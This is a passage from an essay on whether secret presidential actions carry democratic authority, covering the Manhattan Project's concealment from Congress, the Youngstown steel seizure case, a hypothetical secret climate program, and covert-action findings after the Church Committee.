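On February 18, 1944, Stimson, Bush, and Marshall met with Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, in his office, along with John McCormack, the majority leader, and Joseph Martin, the minority leader. Stimson explained the project's history and cost, Bush described the science and how destructive the bomb was likely to be, and Marshall explained how it might help win the war. The congressmen promised their full support and agreed to get the money through committee without revealing its purpose. Bush found the meeting "most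 reassuring".

In June, Stimson and Bush briefed four senators: Alben Barkley and Wallace White, the majority and minority leaders, and Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges, the senior Democrat and Republican on the subcommittee that handled military spending. Thomas later described the meeting in a memoir, which *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson discusses in *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, a Statecraft interview about her research on the appropriation. Thomas wrote that he had never heard of fission and was astonished to learn that a single plane might soon carry a bomb vastly more powerful than TNT. He had little basis for questioning what Bush told him, and he could not ask anyone else. One senator was invited by telephone an hour beforehand and instructed not to tell even his staff where he was going.

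The money went into the military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". Edmondson read the records of the floor debates and found no real discussion of the bill's contents. The hearings included many questions about matters such as cadet training, but none about that line. The journalist Tim Weiner considers the line the origin of the "black budget", the practice of hiding secret programs under vague headings in spending bills.

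Accounts differ about how much Congress knew. The National Counterintelligence Center names seven legislators at the 1944 briefings, while Edmondson says seven or eight. Edmondson gives the 1944 appropriation as $800 million, above the planners' minimum estimate of $600 million. A larger discrepancy appears in the War Department's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), which Robert Patterson, Stimson's deputy, wrote that February. Patterson wrote that he and Marshall had repeatedly told a House subcommittee, off the record, that the Army needed some of the large sums it requested for the Manhattan project, but had described the project only "in a general way".

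These accounts are compatible if one distinguishes knowing that a secret project existed from knowing what it was. By the end of 1944, at least seven members of Congress knew about the bomb. More knew they were funding a very expensive project that the Army would not explain.

Patterson warned Stimson of "growing restlessness" among members of the second group who had heard rumors of waste and could learn nothing official. Two weeks earlier he had asked another House subcommittee to let the Army move more money into the "expediting production" account. He told its members that the project was extremely secret, that the president had directed it, and that it had already cost $1.2 billion. He refused to answer several of their other questions, but the subcommittee did not object.

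Albert Engel, a Republican congressman from Michigan who liked to inspect Army sites for waste, did object. A year after the Army talked him out of visiting the project in Tennessee, he wrote to Stimson that he had heard it involved "breaking down the atom", and that a barrel of the product would destroy Berlin and keep it burning for a year. He found this incredible. He threatened to fight the Army's budget and to air the rumors publicly unless someone told him more. Patterson met with Engel and said that he did not know the nature of the project himself.

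Stimson and another congressman persuaded Engel not to raise the matter on the House floor by promising him a visit. In May 1945 Engel and four other members of the House Appropriations Committee spent two days at the Tennessee site and came home ready to support the next budget. General Leslie Groves, the Army officer in charge of the project, wrote that they had even asked whether he needed more money, though Edmondson warns that Groves's stories are not always reliable.

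Wellerstein suggests that the project's leaders kept it secret partly because they feared interference from Congress. They thought that the Germans probably could not stop the bomb even if they learned about it, but that Congress could, by cutting off the money or forcing a public debate. If so, one purpose of the secrecy was to keep the legislature from making a decision that belonged to it. Officials also had military reasons for secrecy, because they wanted to surprise the enemy and feared that Germany would speed up its own program if it learned about theirs. But those reasons support asking Congress in closed session, as Stimson eventually did, better than they support waiting until 1944.

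### Who else knew

Harry Truman had been one of the senators asking questions. He chaired a committee that investigated waste in war spending. When the committee decided to visit the project's plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, the War Department refused, and Stimson persuaded Truman to drop the inquiry. In late 1943 a *Washington Post* columnist reported that the committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar project there. The Office of Censorship, which supervised the wartime press, got the story withdrawn before it spread widely.

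Truman became vice president in January 1945, and Roosevelt still did not tell him about the project, although Wallace had taken part in the planning as vice president. According to the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Leaders*, Truman did not learn that the project existed until the day after Roosevelt died in April. By June 1 he had agreed that the United States should use the bomb on Japan. When voters chose Truman the previous November to take over if Roosevelt died, neither they nor Truman knew that the job would include this decision.

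In *Why Congress* (2023), Philip Wallach counts keeping the secret among Congress's finest moments, according to PostModernConservative. The restraint may well deserve admiration, since a single angry speech could have given the project away. But Truman trusted Stimson rather than examining the project and concluding for himself that it deserved protection. Stimson turned out to have been telling him the truth about its importance.

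Most of the project's workers knew even less than the politicians. Groves wanted each person to know only what their job required. Managers at one uranium plant gave workers a plausible but false account of what they were making. At Hanford, most employees knew only that their work mattered to the war, according to the Oregon History Project's *Richland Villager Headline, It's Atomic Bombs*. They learned what the work was for on August 6, 1945, from a special edition of the local paper.

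About 1,500 people lived on the Hanford land before the government took it under its war powers in early 1943, according to the National Park Service's *About Hanford*. They had a better claim than most to be told why. The planners wanted an isolated site because they worried about accidents, and the December 1942 report mentioned a very small chance that an accident would destroy all life over a large area. People who remained nearby could not object to that risk because they could not know about it.

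The project's security officers handled more than 1,500 leaks of classified information, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*. Most seem to have been accidental. In 1943 the officers grew alarmed about several Protestant clergymen in the South who had preached about the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium 235, comparing it unfavorably with the power of God. The officers traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

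American counterintelligence agents found no German espionage against the project, so its secrecy apparently worked against Germany. It was less effective against the Soviet Union. The agents knew by February 1943 that Soviet officials were obtaining information from the project's laboratory at Berkeley, and spies at Los Alamos later passed on much more. In 1944, some Soviet officials knew more about the bomb than nearly every member of Congress did.

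### What DuPont got for saying yes

Private companies did much of the project's work. The chemical company DuPont had one of the largest jobs, building and running the plutonium plants at Hanford, but its executives did not want it. Walter Carpenter, the company's president, compared the task to inventing perpetual motion, according to the Nuclear Museum. The executives also feared more of the accusations of war profiteering that the company had faced since the First World War.

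The president's authority helped change their minds. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's public account of the project, the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth wrote that DuPont accepted only because the War Department considered the work of the utmost importance and Groves said that Roosevelt personally agreed. As far as this account goes, the company relied on a general's word about what the president thought and had no letter from the president himself.

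DuPont's board then had to approve the contract. Groves liked to say that the directors found papers about the project face down in front of them, heard that the government considered it vital, and voted yes without turning the papers over. In Voices of the Manhattan Project's *Walter S. Carpenter's Interview*, Carpenter confirmed that the board had ratified the decision, but he couldn't remember the papers and suspected Groves of being "a little dramatic". If Groves's story is true, the directors, much like most of Congress, approved the project because people they trusted told them it was important.

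According to Atomic Archive, the company accepted a fee of one dollar above its costs, gave the government all its patents from the work, and promised to leave the bomb business after the war. The government paid the dollar soon after Japan surrendered. Government auditors then noticed that the contract had not run its full term and asked for 33 cents back. Groves recounted this in his memoir, in a passage reprinted in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial*.

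The protection against losses was much more valuable than the fee. In December 1942, Bush's committee had asked Roosevelt to authorize contracts under which the government would cover all of a contractor's costs, defend it against lawsuits and pay any judgments or settlements. The protection would cover deaths, injuries and property damage from any cause connected with the work. The committee argued that no company could reasonably carry such risks, especially since people might claim years later that the plants had made them ill, and the company would struggle to disprove this.

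DuPont got an official reason to take part and protection against financial ruin, but neither gave the citizens' institutions a say in the project. However, DuPont gave up the profits, the patents and eventually the plant, so nobody could fairly accuse it of using the president's name to acquire the technology for itself. This makes its position easier to defend than if it had stood to own what it built.

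### Whether the public or a statute had allowed it

Editors generally complied with the wartime press code's request not to mention new or secret weapons. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked them not to mention atomic energy, uranium or a list of other substances either. Groves had been reluctant at first because he feared the request might do more harm than good.

One could argue that this was a rough form of second-order publicity. The public accepted that there would be secret weapons and knew roughly how the government kept them out of the papers. But the public had not been debating whether the executive could hide a weapon from the legislature that was paying for it. Groves applied his rule that people should know only what their jobs required even to members of Congress, and voters could not have learned from any public rule that their representatives might not qualify to know.

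The statutes are harder to assess. In December 1941, Congress declared war and passed the First War Powers Act, which allowed the president to exempt war contracts from many of the usual rules. Every dollar the project spent came from a bill Congress had passed. The phrase "expediting production" is broad enough to include producing a bomb. When the Statecraft interviewer asked Edmondson whether the phrase was meant to give the project legal cover, she did not know.

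A reasonable lawyer could therefore have told Roosevelt that the project was legal, at least after the country went to war. But in Fuller's example of justified secrecy, the legislature knowingly paid for research into a weapon, and most members of Congress did not know they were doing so. The statutes gave the executive money and wide discretion without recording a decision by Congress to build an atomic bomb.

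### Whether anyone could approve it afterwards

If a restaurant manager orders forty chairs without permission, the owner can send them back, so her decision to keep them is a meaningful ratification. If he opens her last bottle of a rare wine for a customer, she can say that she would have agreed, or she can fire him, but she can't have the wine back. Much of the Manhattan Project was similarly impossible to undo by the time Americans heard about it.

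Seven congressional leaders from both parties learned about the project more than a year before anyone used an atomic bomb, and they could have refused the money. Their agreement is the strongest evidence that an institution representing citizens approved the project. But they had heard only from its advocates and could not consult their staff, their colleagues or independent scientists. The Army had also begun building the plants long before they agreed. Because the leaders also agreed to prevent discussion of the project, their approval took the place of everyone else's.

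The votes of the other members count for less. Most of them accepted their leaders' assurance that the money was for essential secret work, which was sensible in a war. Their votes can hardly be treated as acquiescence in an atomic bomb, because even if they knowingly let their leaders decide for them, they thought the decision was about ordinary military production, or at most about some unexplained secret.

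The declaration of war has a similar limit. It gave the president the task of winning, which includes developing weapons, but it did not require anyone to consider whether some weapons would change the world so much that they needed a separate decision.

The government told the public about the project in a White House statement on August 6, 1945. Officials had spent weeks drafting it, according to Prologue Magazine. Truman received the text on July 30, and an editor's introduction to his *White House Press Release on Hiroshima* (1945) describes his approval of it as, in effect, the final go-ahead for the attack. The public could respond to the project only after the bombing and the announcement.

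The government released Smyth's report, which covered the project's science and administration, within three days of the bombing of Nagasaki, according to *The Manhattan Project and public communication* (2026). A few days before Hiroshima, officials were still arguing about whether to publish it, and the British had doubts. The report disclosed a remarkable amount about a program whose existence had been secret the week before. But it was less helpful for deciding whom to hold responsible. Smyth attributed the two major decisions of late 1941 to Bush, who had first consulted scientists and administrators, so a reader could easily have concluded that the president was a minor figure.

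A Gallup poll in August 1945 found that 85 percent of Americans approved of using the bomb on Japanese cities. The historian Robert Messer notes that Japan's surrender within days convinced almost everyone that the bomb had ended the war. Few people outside the government could know how much of its ability to fight Japan had already lost. Better information might not have changed many minds in a country that had been at war for almost four years, but the poll measured approval of the victory more than of the process that led to it. In Mokrosinska's terms, it is evidence that the public thought events had vindicated the project, but it is not evidence that Roosevelt had the right to start it without them.

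A democratic government can have its own citizens' authority for a project without having any from the other people the project affects. According to an introduction to the White House's *Press Release Alerting the Nation About the Atomic Bomb* (1945), the first bomb killed 80,000 people instantly and the second killed 35,000. Even an open vote in Congress in 1942 would have given the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki no say, as is true of most decisions in war.

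The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is the best candidate for ratification. The Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) held hearings, where Groves testified in November 1945. Congress and the public then argued for months about who should control atomic energy. The act gave control to a civilian commission, which took over from the Army in January 1947. It also created a joint committee of Congress and required the commission to keep that committee fully informed.

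In 1946 Congress could have left the Army in charge, or stopped making bombs and closed the plants. It chose to continue the program under new rules, and so approved it from then on. It also decided openly which kinds of atomic information the government should keep secret, a decision that had been missing since 1942. Dahl thought that specialists still made the most important nuclear choices, but from 1946 voters at least knew that these choices existed.

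The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 came too late for Congress to decide whether atomic weapons should exist, or whether the United States should be the first to use them. Congress also didn't have to say whether Roosevelt should have asked it earlier. A member could have voted for civilian control while thinking the secrecy had been either necessary or outrageous.

When DuPont later agreed to build another atomic plant for the government, it accepted the same terms as at Hanford. It again said it had not wanted the work and asked for assurances from the highest levels of government that the work was vital. This time, though, the public could read about the deal in Time's *How to Make a Buck* before the government had chosen a site.

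## The Steel Seizure case and approval that Congress does not know of

On April 8, 1952, President Truman ordered the government to take over most of the country's steel mills. He announced the decision on television that evening and wrote to Congress the next morning, whereas Roosevelt had kept the atomic bomb from nearly all of Congress for years. Truman lost in the Supreme Court eight weeks later. American lawyers usually start with that case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), when they ask whether a president may act without Congress. But the justices were judging an act that everyone knew about, and some of their reasoning is hard to apply to a secret one.

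### What Truman did

American soldiers had been fighting in Korea for almost two years. At home, the steel companies and their union could not agree on a new contract. Truman sent the dispute to the federal Wage Stabilization Board, which proposed a settlement that the union accepted and the companies rejected. The union then called a strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9. A few hours before the strike was due to start, Truman signed an executive order telling Charles Sawyer, the secretary of commerce, to take possession of the mills and keep them running. The company presidents stayed on as managers for the government.

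At 10:30 that night, Truman warned in his *Radio and Television Address to the American People* (1952) that if steel production stopped, the country would have to stop making shells and bombs for the troops. His message to Congress the next morning (Truman Library, 1952) listed alternatives Congress might prefer, including letting the strike go ahead, and left the choice to its members. He said he would keep the mills running if they did nothing.

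Truman wrote again on April 21, when some senators wanted to deny him the money to operate the mills. In the letter, which is in the Truman Library, he said that Congress could reject what he had done but should then pass a law offering another solution. He kept secret some military evidence that he thought would help the enemy, but he did not hide the decision itself.

The companies obeyed under protest and sued. A district judge ruled against the government on April 30, an appeals court put that ruling on hold the same day, and the Supreme Court heard the case on May 12. On June 2 it ruled against Truman six to three, according to Annenberg Classroom.

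Truman gave up the mills at once, and the strike began that day. In his *Special Message to the Congress on the Steel Strike* (1952), he asked for a law letting him take the mills back. The Senate refused, 47 to 32, and asked him instead to use the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, under which a court could delay the strike for up to 80 days. Truman thought this unfair to workers who had already waited 99 days. He had lost again, but this time elected representatives had voted on the question.

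### What the justices decided

Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's power to issue the order had to come either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute gave Truman that power, and in 1947 Congress had voted down a proposal to let presidents seize plants to stop strikes. Truman's position as commander in chief did not give him the power either, because keeping labor disputes from stopping production was a job for lawmakers, not military authorities. In Black's view, the order set out a policy and rules for carrying it out, much as a statute does, and only Congress can make laws.

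Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but thought that presidential power was less fixed than this. It depended on what Congress had done. He distinguished three situations, in what he called a "somewhat over-simplified grouping":

- Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication. The president's authority is then at its maximum, because it includes all the president's own power plus all that Congress can delegate.
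- Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority. The president can rely only on independent presidential powers, but there is a "zone of twilight" where the president and Congress may share authority or where nobody is sure who has it. Congressional "inertia, indifference or quiescence" may sometimes, at least as a practical matter, enable the president to act.
- The act is incompatible with the expressed or implied will of Congress. The president's power is then "at its lowest ebb", and consists of the president's own constitutional powers minus any that Congress has over the matter. A court can uphold the act only by finding that Congress may not legislate on the subject at all.

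Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group. The government admitted that no statute authorized it, and Congress had provided other procedures that Truman had not used.

The government had cited Roosevelt's seizure of an aircraft plant in June 1941, which Jackson had publicly defended as Roosevelt's attorney general. Jackson rejected the argument, writing that a judge could not treat a lawyer's self-serving press statements as authority, even if the judge had been that lawyer.

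Justice Felix Frankfurter noted that Congress had authorized seizures at least 16 times since 1916, always with limits, and thought its refusal to do so in 1947 was therefore deliberate. But he also argued that the Constitution's words get part of their meaning from how the government has worked. A systematic and unbroken practice by presidents, "long pursued to the knowledge of the Congress and never before questioned", may count as a gloss on the executive power. His example was the temporary withdrawal of public land from sale, which presidents had done 252 times over 80 years before the Court approved it in 1915. For peacetime seizures like Truman's, he found three possible precedents, all between June and December 1941.

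### Why Congress has to know

Frankfurter did not explain why the practice must be known to Congress, but presumably it is because silence suggests consent only when the silent party knows what is happening. If a man parks in his neighbor's driveway every night for ten years while she watches, he can reasonably conclude that she doesn't mind. He can't conclude that if he parks there only when she is abroad and leaves before she returns. Similarly, under property law, a person who occupies someone else's land for long enough can become its owner, but only if the occupation was open enough for the original owner to notice.

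Acquiescence therefore depends on knowledge, but it is not obvious who must know, or how much. The seven leaders who knew about the atomic bomb in 1944 promised to stay silent, and their silence was hardly acceptance by Congress. A reasonable test might be whether enough members knew for Congress to act, such as by holding a hearing or changing a law. A federal appeals court later took a similar view in the litigation over telephone records.

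Members also need to know what power the president is claiming. Suppose Congress hears that the Navy is laying cables on the seabed and assumes that a statute on undersea research allows it. If the president is claiming a constitutional right to lay cables anywhere, the members' silence does not mean they accept that claim.

Congress's silence is weak evidence of approval, even when its members are well informed. They may disagree with each other, have more urgent business, or prefer to let the president take the blame. They may also oppose the president but lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. Congress knew about the steel seizure for eight weeks and passed nothing in response, and the Court's majority did not treat this as consent.

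The dissenters relied on openness too. Chief Justice Fred Vinson argued that nobody had reason to fear a dictator when Truman had told Congress immediately and promised to respect its decision. Vinson cited several precedents, including Roosevelt's decision to send troops to Iceland in 1941, which Congress learned about on the day they arrived. Vinson would have given the president much more room than Black did, but his argument is hard to extend to a president who tells nobody.

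### What secrecy does to Jackson's categories

An authorization from Congress holds whether or not the president announces using it, and a statute can provide for secrecy. The danger is that officials will privately stretch a general statute to cover something nobody in Congress had in mind. Jackson liked emergency statutes partly because the public could read them and learn the limits of the president's powers. If a classified legal opinion widens those limits, the public can no longer learn them by reading the statute. In 2006, for example, the Justice Department argued that Congress's 2001 vote for military force had authorized a secret surveillance program, which would place the program in Jackson's strongest category.

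When Congress is silent, secrecy weakens the president's legal position. The president keeps whatever powers the Constitution gives the office but can't claim more from congressional acquiescence, because Congress can't acquiesce in something it has never heard of. A president who tells nobody will meet little resistance, and a defender of secret power could cite Jackson's phrase about what silence enables "as a practical matter". But a lack of resistance doesn't give the president legal authority to act.

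A president who breaks a prohibition has the weakest legal case and the most to gain from secrecy, because people cannot challenge an act in court if they never learn of it.

### Why a court may not hear the case

Federal courts decide only actual disputes between parties. A person who sues must therefore have standing, which means showing a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that the court could remedy. The steel companies could easily show this because Sawyer was running their mills.

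The target of a secret program is in a worse position. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights workers challenged a surveillance law because they believed the government was likely to intercept their calls abroad. The Supreme Court ruled against them, 5 to 4, because they could not show that the government had intercepted their calls or certainly would. They had little way to show this because the government keeps its list of targets secret.

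A plaintiff can also lack standing because everybody shares the injury. In *United States v. Richardson* (1974), a taxpayer wanted the CIA's spending published, and cited the Constitution's requirement of regular public accounts. The Court held that he lacked standing because he had suffered nothing that other citizens had not. It accepted that perhaps nobody could sue, which would leave the matter to Congress and ultimately the voters. Voters are a poor substitute for a court when the complaint is that they can't see what the government is doing. Harm to millions of people can still support a lawsuit after *Richardson* if the injury is concrete, as it is for a farmer whose harvest is ruined, even if many other farmers lose theirs too.

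Even if someone has standing to sue, the government may invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The leading case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), began when an Air Force bomber carrying secret electronic equipment crashed in Georgia in 1948. The widows of three civilians on board sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal although no judge had read the report. When the report became public decades later, it described maintenance failures but contained almost nothing about the secret equipment. Vinson wrote the Court's opinion, and Black, Frankfurter and Jackson dissented.

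The government has an argument for the privilege, since enemies can read court records too. A judge can sometimes exclude the secret evidence and let the case continue. But when the program itself is the secret, excluding it may leave nothing to try, and the judge may have to dismiss the case.

### One secret order under three laws

Suppose a president secretly orders Air Force tankers to spray sulfur particles high over the Pacific to cool the planet. A few advisers and commanders know the purpose, but the crews think they are testing fuel. The particles will alter rainfall on several continents, and if the flights stop suddenly after some years, temperatures could rise quickly. The Air Force pays for the flights from its ordinary fuel budget.

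In one version, Congress has passed a statute letting the president take "all necessary measures" against extreme heat. The members who voted for it were thinking of cooling centers and emergency water deliveries. A government lawyer writes a classified memo concluding that cooling the planet is also a necessary measure. The statute's wording allows that reading, so the president claims to act in Jackson's strongest category. An opponent could argue that Congress would never have handed over control of the climate in a phrase about heat waves. Because the memo is secret, nobody makes that argument, and the president proceeds on the lawyer's reading.

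In another version, no statute mentions such a project. The lawyer relies on the president's powers over defense and foreign affairs, and adds that three earlier presidents approved small secret tests and Congress never objected. The tests are worthless as precedents because Congress did not know of them. That leaves only the president's own powers, which might support an urgent response to a foreign attack but seem a weak basis for changing the weather in peacetime.

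Frankfurter left open whether Truman could have seized the mills for a short, fixed period that would end automatically unless Congress approved. A president might try something similar with the tankers, since the particles fall out of the air within a year or two. But Congress would have to know about the flights to approve them.

In the last version, Congress has forbidden federal agencies to release such particles without its express approval. The lawyer writes that the ban interferes with the president's command of the armed forces. The president would almost certainly lose in court. Winning would require showing that Congress has no power at all over the matter, but Congress pays for the planes and makes rules for the people who fly them.

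But someone has to bring the case. A wheat farmer in Kansas loses two harvests to drought and suspects the tankers she has read about online. She has a real injury but can't show that the flights caused it, or even that they are anything more than fuel tests. When she asks for the flight records, the government claims the state secrets privilege. The judge dismisses her case, and the flights continue as they would if Congress had authorized them.

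If a pilot leaks the order, the legal differences start to matter, and the farmer or a state government may find a judge willing to stop the flights, though the judge cannot restore the farmer's two lost harvests. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court limited judges' power to issue orders protecting people who are not part of a lawsuit. That limit would probably help the president less than usual here, because a judge cannot protect one farmer in Kansas from the cooling without stopping it for everyone.

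### The case for wider presidential power

Defenders of presidential power often start with *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936). Congress had let Roosevelt ban arms sales to two South American countries at war, and prosecutors charged an arms company with selling machine guns to Bolivia. Justice George Sutherland's opinion upheld the ban and described the president as the "sole organ" of the federal government in international relations. He added that the president has confidential sources of information and that secrecy about what they report may be highly necessary.

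Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* suggests that *Youngstown* and *Curtiss-Wright* may be consistent because Truman acted at home and Roosevelt abroad. That is part of the answer. Jackson added in a footnote that Roosevelt had acted with Congress's permission, so *Curtiss-Wright* did not show that a president could act against its wishes. Sutherland took the phrase "sole organ" from a speech John Marshall made in Congress in 1800, defending President Adams for handing over a fugitive under a treaty. In a part of the speech that Vinson quoted, Marshall said Congress could unquestionably prescribe how the president was to do it.

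The commander-in-chief power is a better basis for some secret acts. Jackson would have given the president the widest latitude in commanding forces against outside enemies. Nobody thinks Roosevelt had to ask Congress to vote on the date of the Normandy landings. The power is harder to rely on when a president uses it to justify something that will mostly affect civilians. Jackson found no idea more "sinister and alarming" than that a president could gain power over the country's internal affairs by sending troops abroad.

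Four of the nine justices in 1952 accepted that a president has some power to act in a grave emergency without a statute. These were the three dissenters and Justice Tom Clark, who voted against Truman only because Congress had already laid down procedures for such a crisis. If an asteroid were a week from hitting Earth, few people would want the president to wait for Congress to pass a law. But that urgency would not explain keeping the action from Congress afterward. Truman told Congress about the steel seizure the next morning.

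Vinson also quoted a government brief from the 1915 case on public land, which described the president as the agent of the people, "responsible directly to them", and not of Congress. John W. Davis, who was now representing the steel companies against Truman, had helped write the brief. Its description of the president supports the view that a president's approval carries the voters' authority, at least for acts the voters can find out about.

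Congress's acquiescence helped a president win in the Supreme Court in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). Iranians had taken American diplomats hostage in Tehran in November 1979. To free them, President Carter agreed to transfer frozen Iranian assets to Iran and move American companies' claims against the country to an international tribunal. An engineering firm that Iran owed more than $3 million wanted to continue its lawsuit in an American court. The Court found that a statute authorized the transfer but that none authorized suspending the claims. It upheld the suspension anyway, partly because Congress had long accepted such settlements by presidents.

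According to a memo in the Reagan Library, from the White House files of future Chief Justice John Roberts, much depends under Jackson's analysis on whether a president acted with Congress's acquiescence or against its opposition. *Dames & Moore* shows that Congress's silence can weigh heavily in a president's favor. But presidents had made the earlier settlements openly, and Congress had passed legislation for distributing the money from them and held hearings on the agreement with Iran. The decision therefore gives little support to a president whose precedents are classified.

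*Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) shows that a president can win even in Jackson's weakest category, when acting against an express statute. Congress had passed a law letting Americans born in Jerusalem have "Israel" listed as their birthplace on their passports. Presidents Bush and Obama refused to apply it because American policy did not recognize any country's sovereignty over the city. The Court held that only the president can recognize foreign governments and their territory, so Congress could not require the executive branch to contradict the president's position on recognition. But the Court declined to read *Curtiss-Wright* as freeing the president from Congress in foreign affairs generally. The Zivotofsky family also knew what the government had done to their son's passport and could sue over it.

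### The tariff ruling and presidential power in 2026

President Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. The act lets a president who has declared an emergency "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property, but it does not mention tariffs. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that the act does not authorize tariffs.

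Chief Justice Roberts, joined on this point by only two other justices, wrote that a president who claims such an extraordinary power must show clear authorization from Congress. The three made no exception for emergencies, and quoted Jackson's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". They also gave weight to the fact that no president had used the act for tariffs in almost half a century. Three more justices reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way. The three dissenters would have read statutes on foreign affairs more broadly. A majority of the Supreme Court also called *Dames & Moore* "exceedingly narrow", which makes it less useful to a president relying on acquiescence.

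The ruling makes the tanker memo harder to defend, but it is narrow. The government had conceded that presidents have no peacetime tariff power of their own, so the Court had to decide only what the statute meant. A president who secretly changed the climate would probably claim independent powers as well as authority under a statute. The small businesses and states that sued over the tariffs also knew what the president had done, because importers had to pay. A court can check whether earlier presidents used a power only if it can find out what they did.

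Other recent decisions have helped presidents. In June 2026 the Court overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of some agencies from dismissal. Turley (2026), in *A New Deal for Presidents?*, welcomed the ruling as an expansion of presidential power, and ABC News' *Despite losses for Trump, Supreme Court enhanced presidential power* (2026) judged that the term as a whole had strengthened the office. Control over officials is different from power to act without Congress, but a president who can dismiss more officials at will may find fewer willing to object to a secret order.

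### Why lawful power is not yet legitimacy

If a court examined the tanker program and decided that "all necessary measures" covered it, the flights would be lawful. But the members of Congress who voted for the statute had been discussing cooling centers, and their constituents could not have guessed that they were giving up a say in the climate. Jackson wrote that a president can be said, "for what it may be worth", to personify the federal sovereignty only when acting with Congress's authorization. The president's claim to do so would be weaker here, because the authorization came from a lawyer's reading of a phrase rather than a decision by Congress to allow the flights.

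Truman's position was almost the reverse. He had no legal power to seize the mills, and Congress had decided not to give presidents that power, so the citizens' institutions had not made the decision he ordered. But he acted in public, the government could return the mills, and the people he might have harmed could take him to court. Congress could have approved the seizure later, as Justice William Douglas pointed out, and when Truman asked for a law, the senators knew what they were refusing. A president with a secret order may have a stronger legal case than Truman had while giving the country much less say in what happens to it.

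## Presidential findings for covert action

Presidents must make a finding before any covert action. Congress has probably regulated these findings more closely than any other kind of secret presidential approval. It began regulating them after almost three decades in which it was often hard to tell who had approved a covert operation, or whether anyone had.

### Approval before findings

The National Security Act of 1947 created the CIA without specifically mentioning covert operations. It also set up the National Security Council, a group of senior officials who advise the president, and let the council assign the CIA "other functions and duties related to intelligence". In December 1947 the council issued a top secret directive authorizing the agency to conduct covert operations, according to the Church Committee's *Alleged Assassination Plots Involving Foreign Leaders* (1975). Any statutory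 basis for these operations had to come from that phrase about "other functions", much as the lawyer in the tanker example found authority to control the climate in "all necessary measures".

The National Security Council treated covert action as a matter for the executive branch alone. According to the State Department's *U.S. Covert Actions and Counter-Insurgency Programs*, it chose the CIA partly because the agency had money it could spend without the usual paperwork, which reduced the risk of exposure in Washington. In June 1948 a new directive, NSC 10/2, expanded the agency's task to include sabotage, economic warfare and help for resistance movements. The CIA was to plan these operations so that, if anyone uncovered them, the government could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility".

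Plausible deniability at first meant hiding the American role from other countries, and officials could still keep a clear record among themselves. But the Church Committee found that officials had expanded the practice to hide the decisions of presidents and their senior staff. Subordinates told their superiors less so that the superiors could truthfully deny knowledge, and people discussed operations in euphemisms.

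From 1955, a committee of officials called the Special Group approved covert operations, and its chairman usually decided which ones the president needed to consider. The State Department counts 163 approvals under President Kennedy and 142 under President Johnson up to February 1967. But the group and its successors individually considered only about 14 percent of the several thousand projects the CIA undertook from 1961. The rest were cheap and low-risk, but until 1963 the CIA director decided which projects the group would see.

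### What the Church Committee found

In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church investigated American involvement in plots against five foreign leaders. Americans had started plots to kill two of them, Fidel Castro of Cuba and Patrice Lumumba of the Congo, though neither plot succeeded. The other three died in coups or kidnappings carried out by local people whom American officials had encouraged.

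The Church Committee could seldom establish what presidents had authorized. According to its *Findings and Conclusions*, the evidence supported a reasonable inference that President Eisenhower had approved the plot against Lumumba, but too many of his officials contradicted it for the committee to make a finding. The committee also lacked sufficient evidence that any president had authorized the attempts on Castro's life. The record was clearer for Rafael Trujillo, the Dominican dictator. By May 1961, President Kennedy knew that dissidents with American guns intended to kill Trujillo. The day before they did, Kennedy cabled that the United States could not condone assassination but would recognize the dissidents' government if they succeeded.

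Deniability had also confused officials inside the government. John McCone, the CIA's director from 1961 to 1965, wrote that phrases such as "dispose of Castro" had meant overthrowing the Cuban government. Richard Helms, who ran covert operations under McCone, took the same words as permission to kill Castro and never asked McCone whether that was right. A senator compared this to Henry II asking who would rid him of Thomas Becket, and Helms agreed. He testified that CIA officers felt they were "hired out to keep those things out of the oval office".

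The Church Committee could not tell whether presidents had approved the assassination plots and hidden their approval well, or whether the CIA had acted without permission. It held the presidents responsible either way, which seems right, but it was too late for voters to do so because Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson were all dead.

### The reforms of 1974, 1980 and 1991

Congress began to change the rules before the committee reported. In December 1974, after press reports about CIA operations in Chile, it passed the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, named after Senator Harold Hughes and Representative Leo Ryan. The amendment cut off money for CIA operations abroad, other than intelligence gathering, unless the president found each one important to national security and reported it to the appropriate committees "in a timely fashion". Presidents could no longer leave these decisions to the Special Group's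 successors. But a timely report could still arrive after the operation had started, and the reports eventually went to eight committees, so many people learned of operations that were meant to be secret.

The Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 cut the number of committees that had to be notified of covert action from eight to two, the House and Senate intelligence committees. It also made advance notice the normal rule, with notice to the Gang of Eight alone as the exception.

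In 1991 Congress replaced Hughes-Ryan with the present statute, section 3093 of title 50 of the U.S. Code. It acted after learning that President Reagan had signed a finding for an arms shipment that had already taken place. The new law extended the finding requirement from the CIA's covert actions to those of any part of the government.

### The rules one by one

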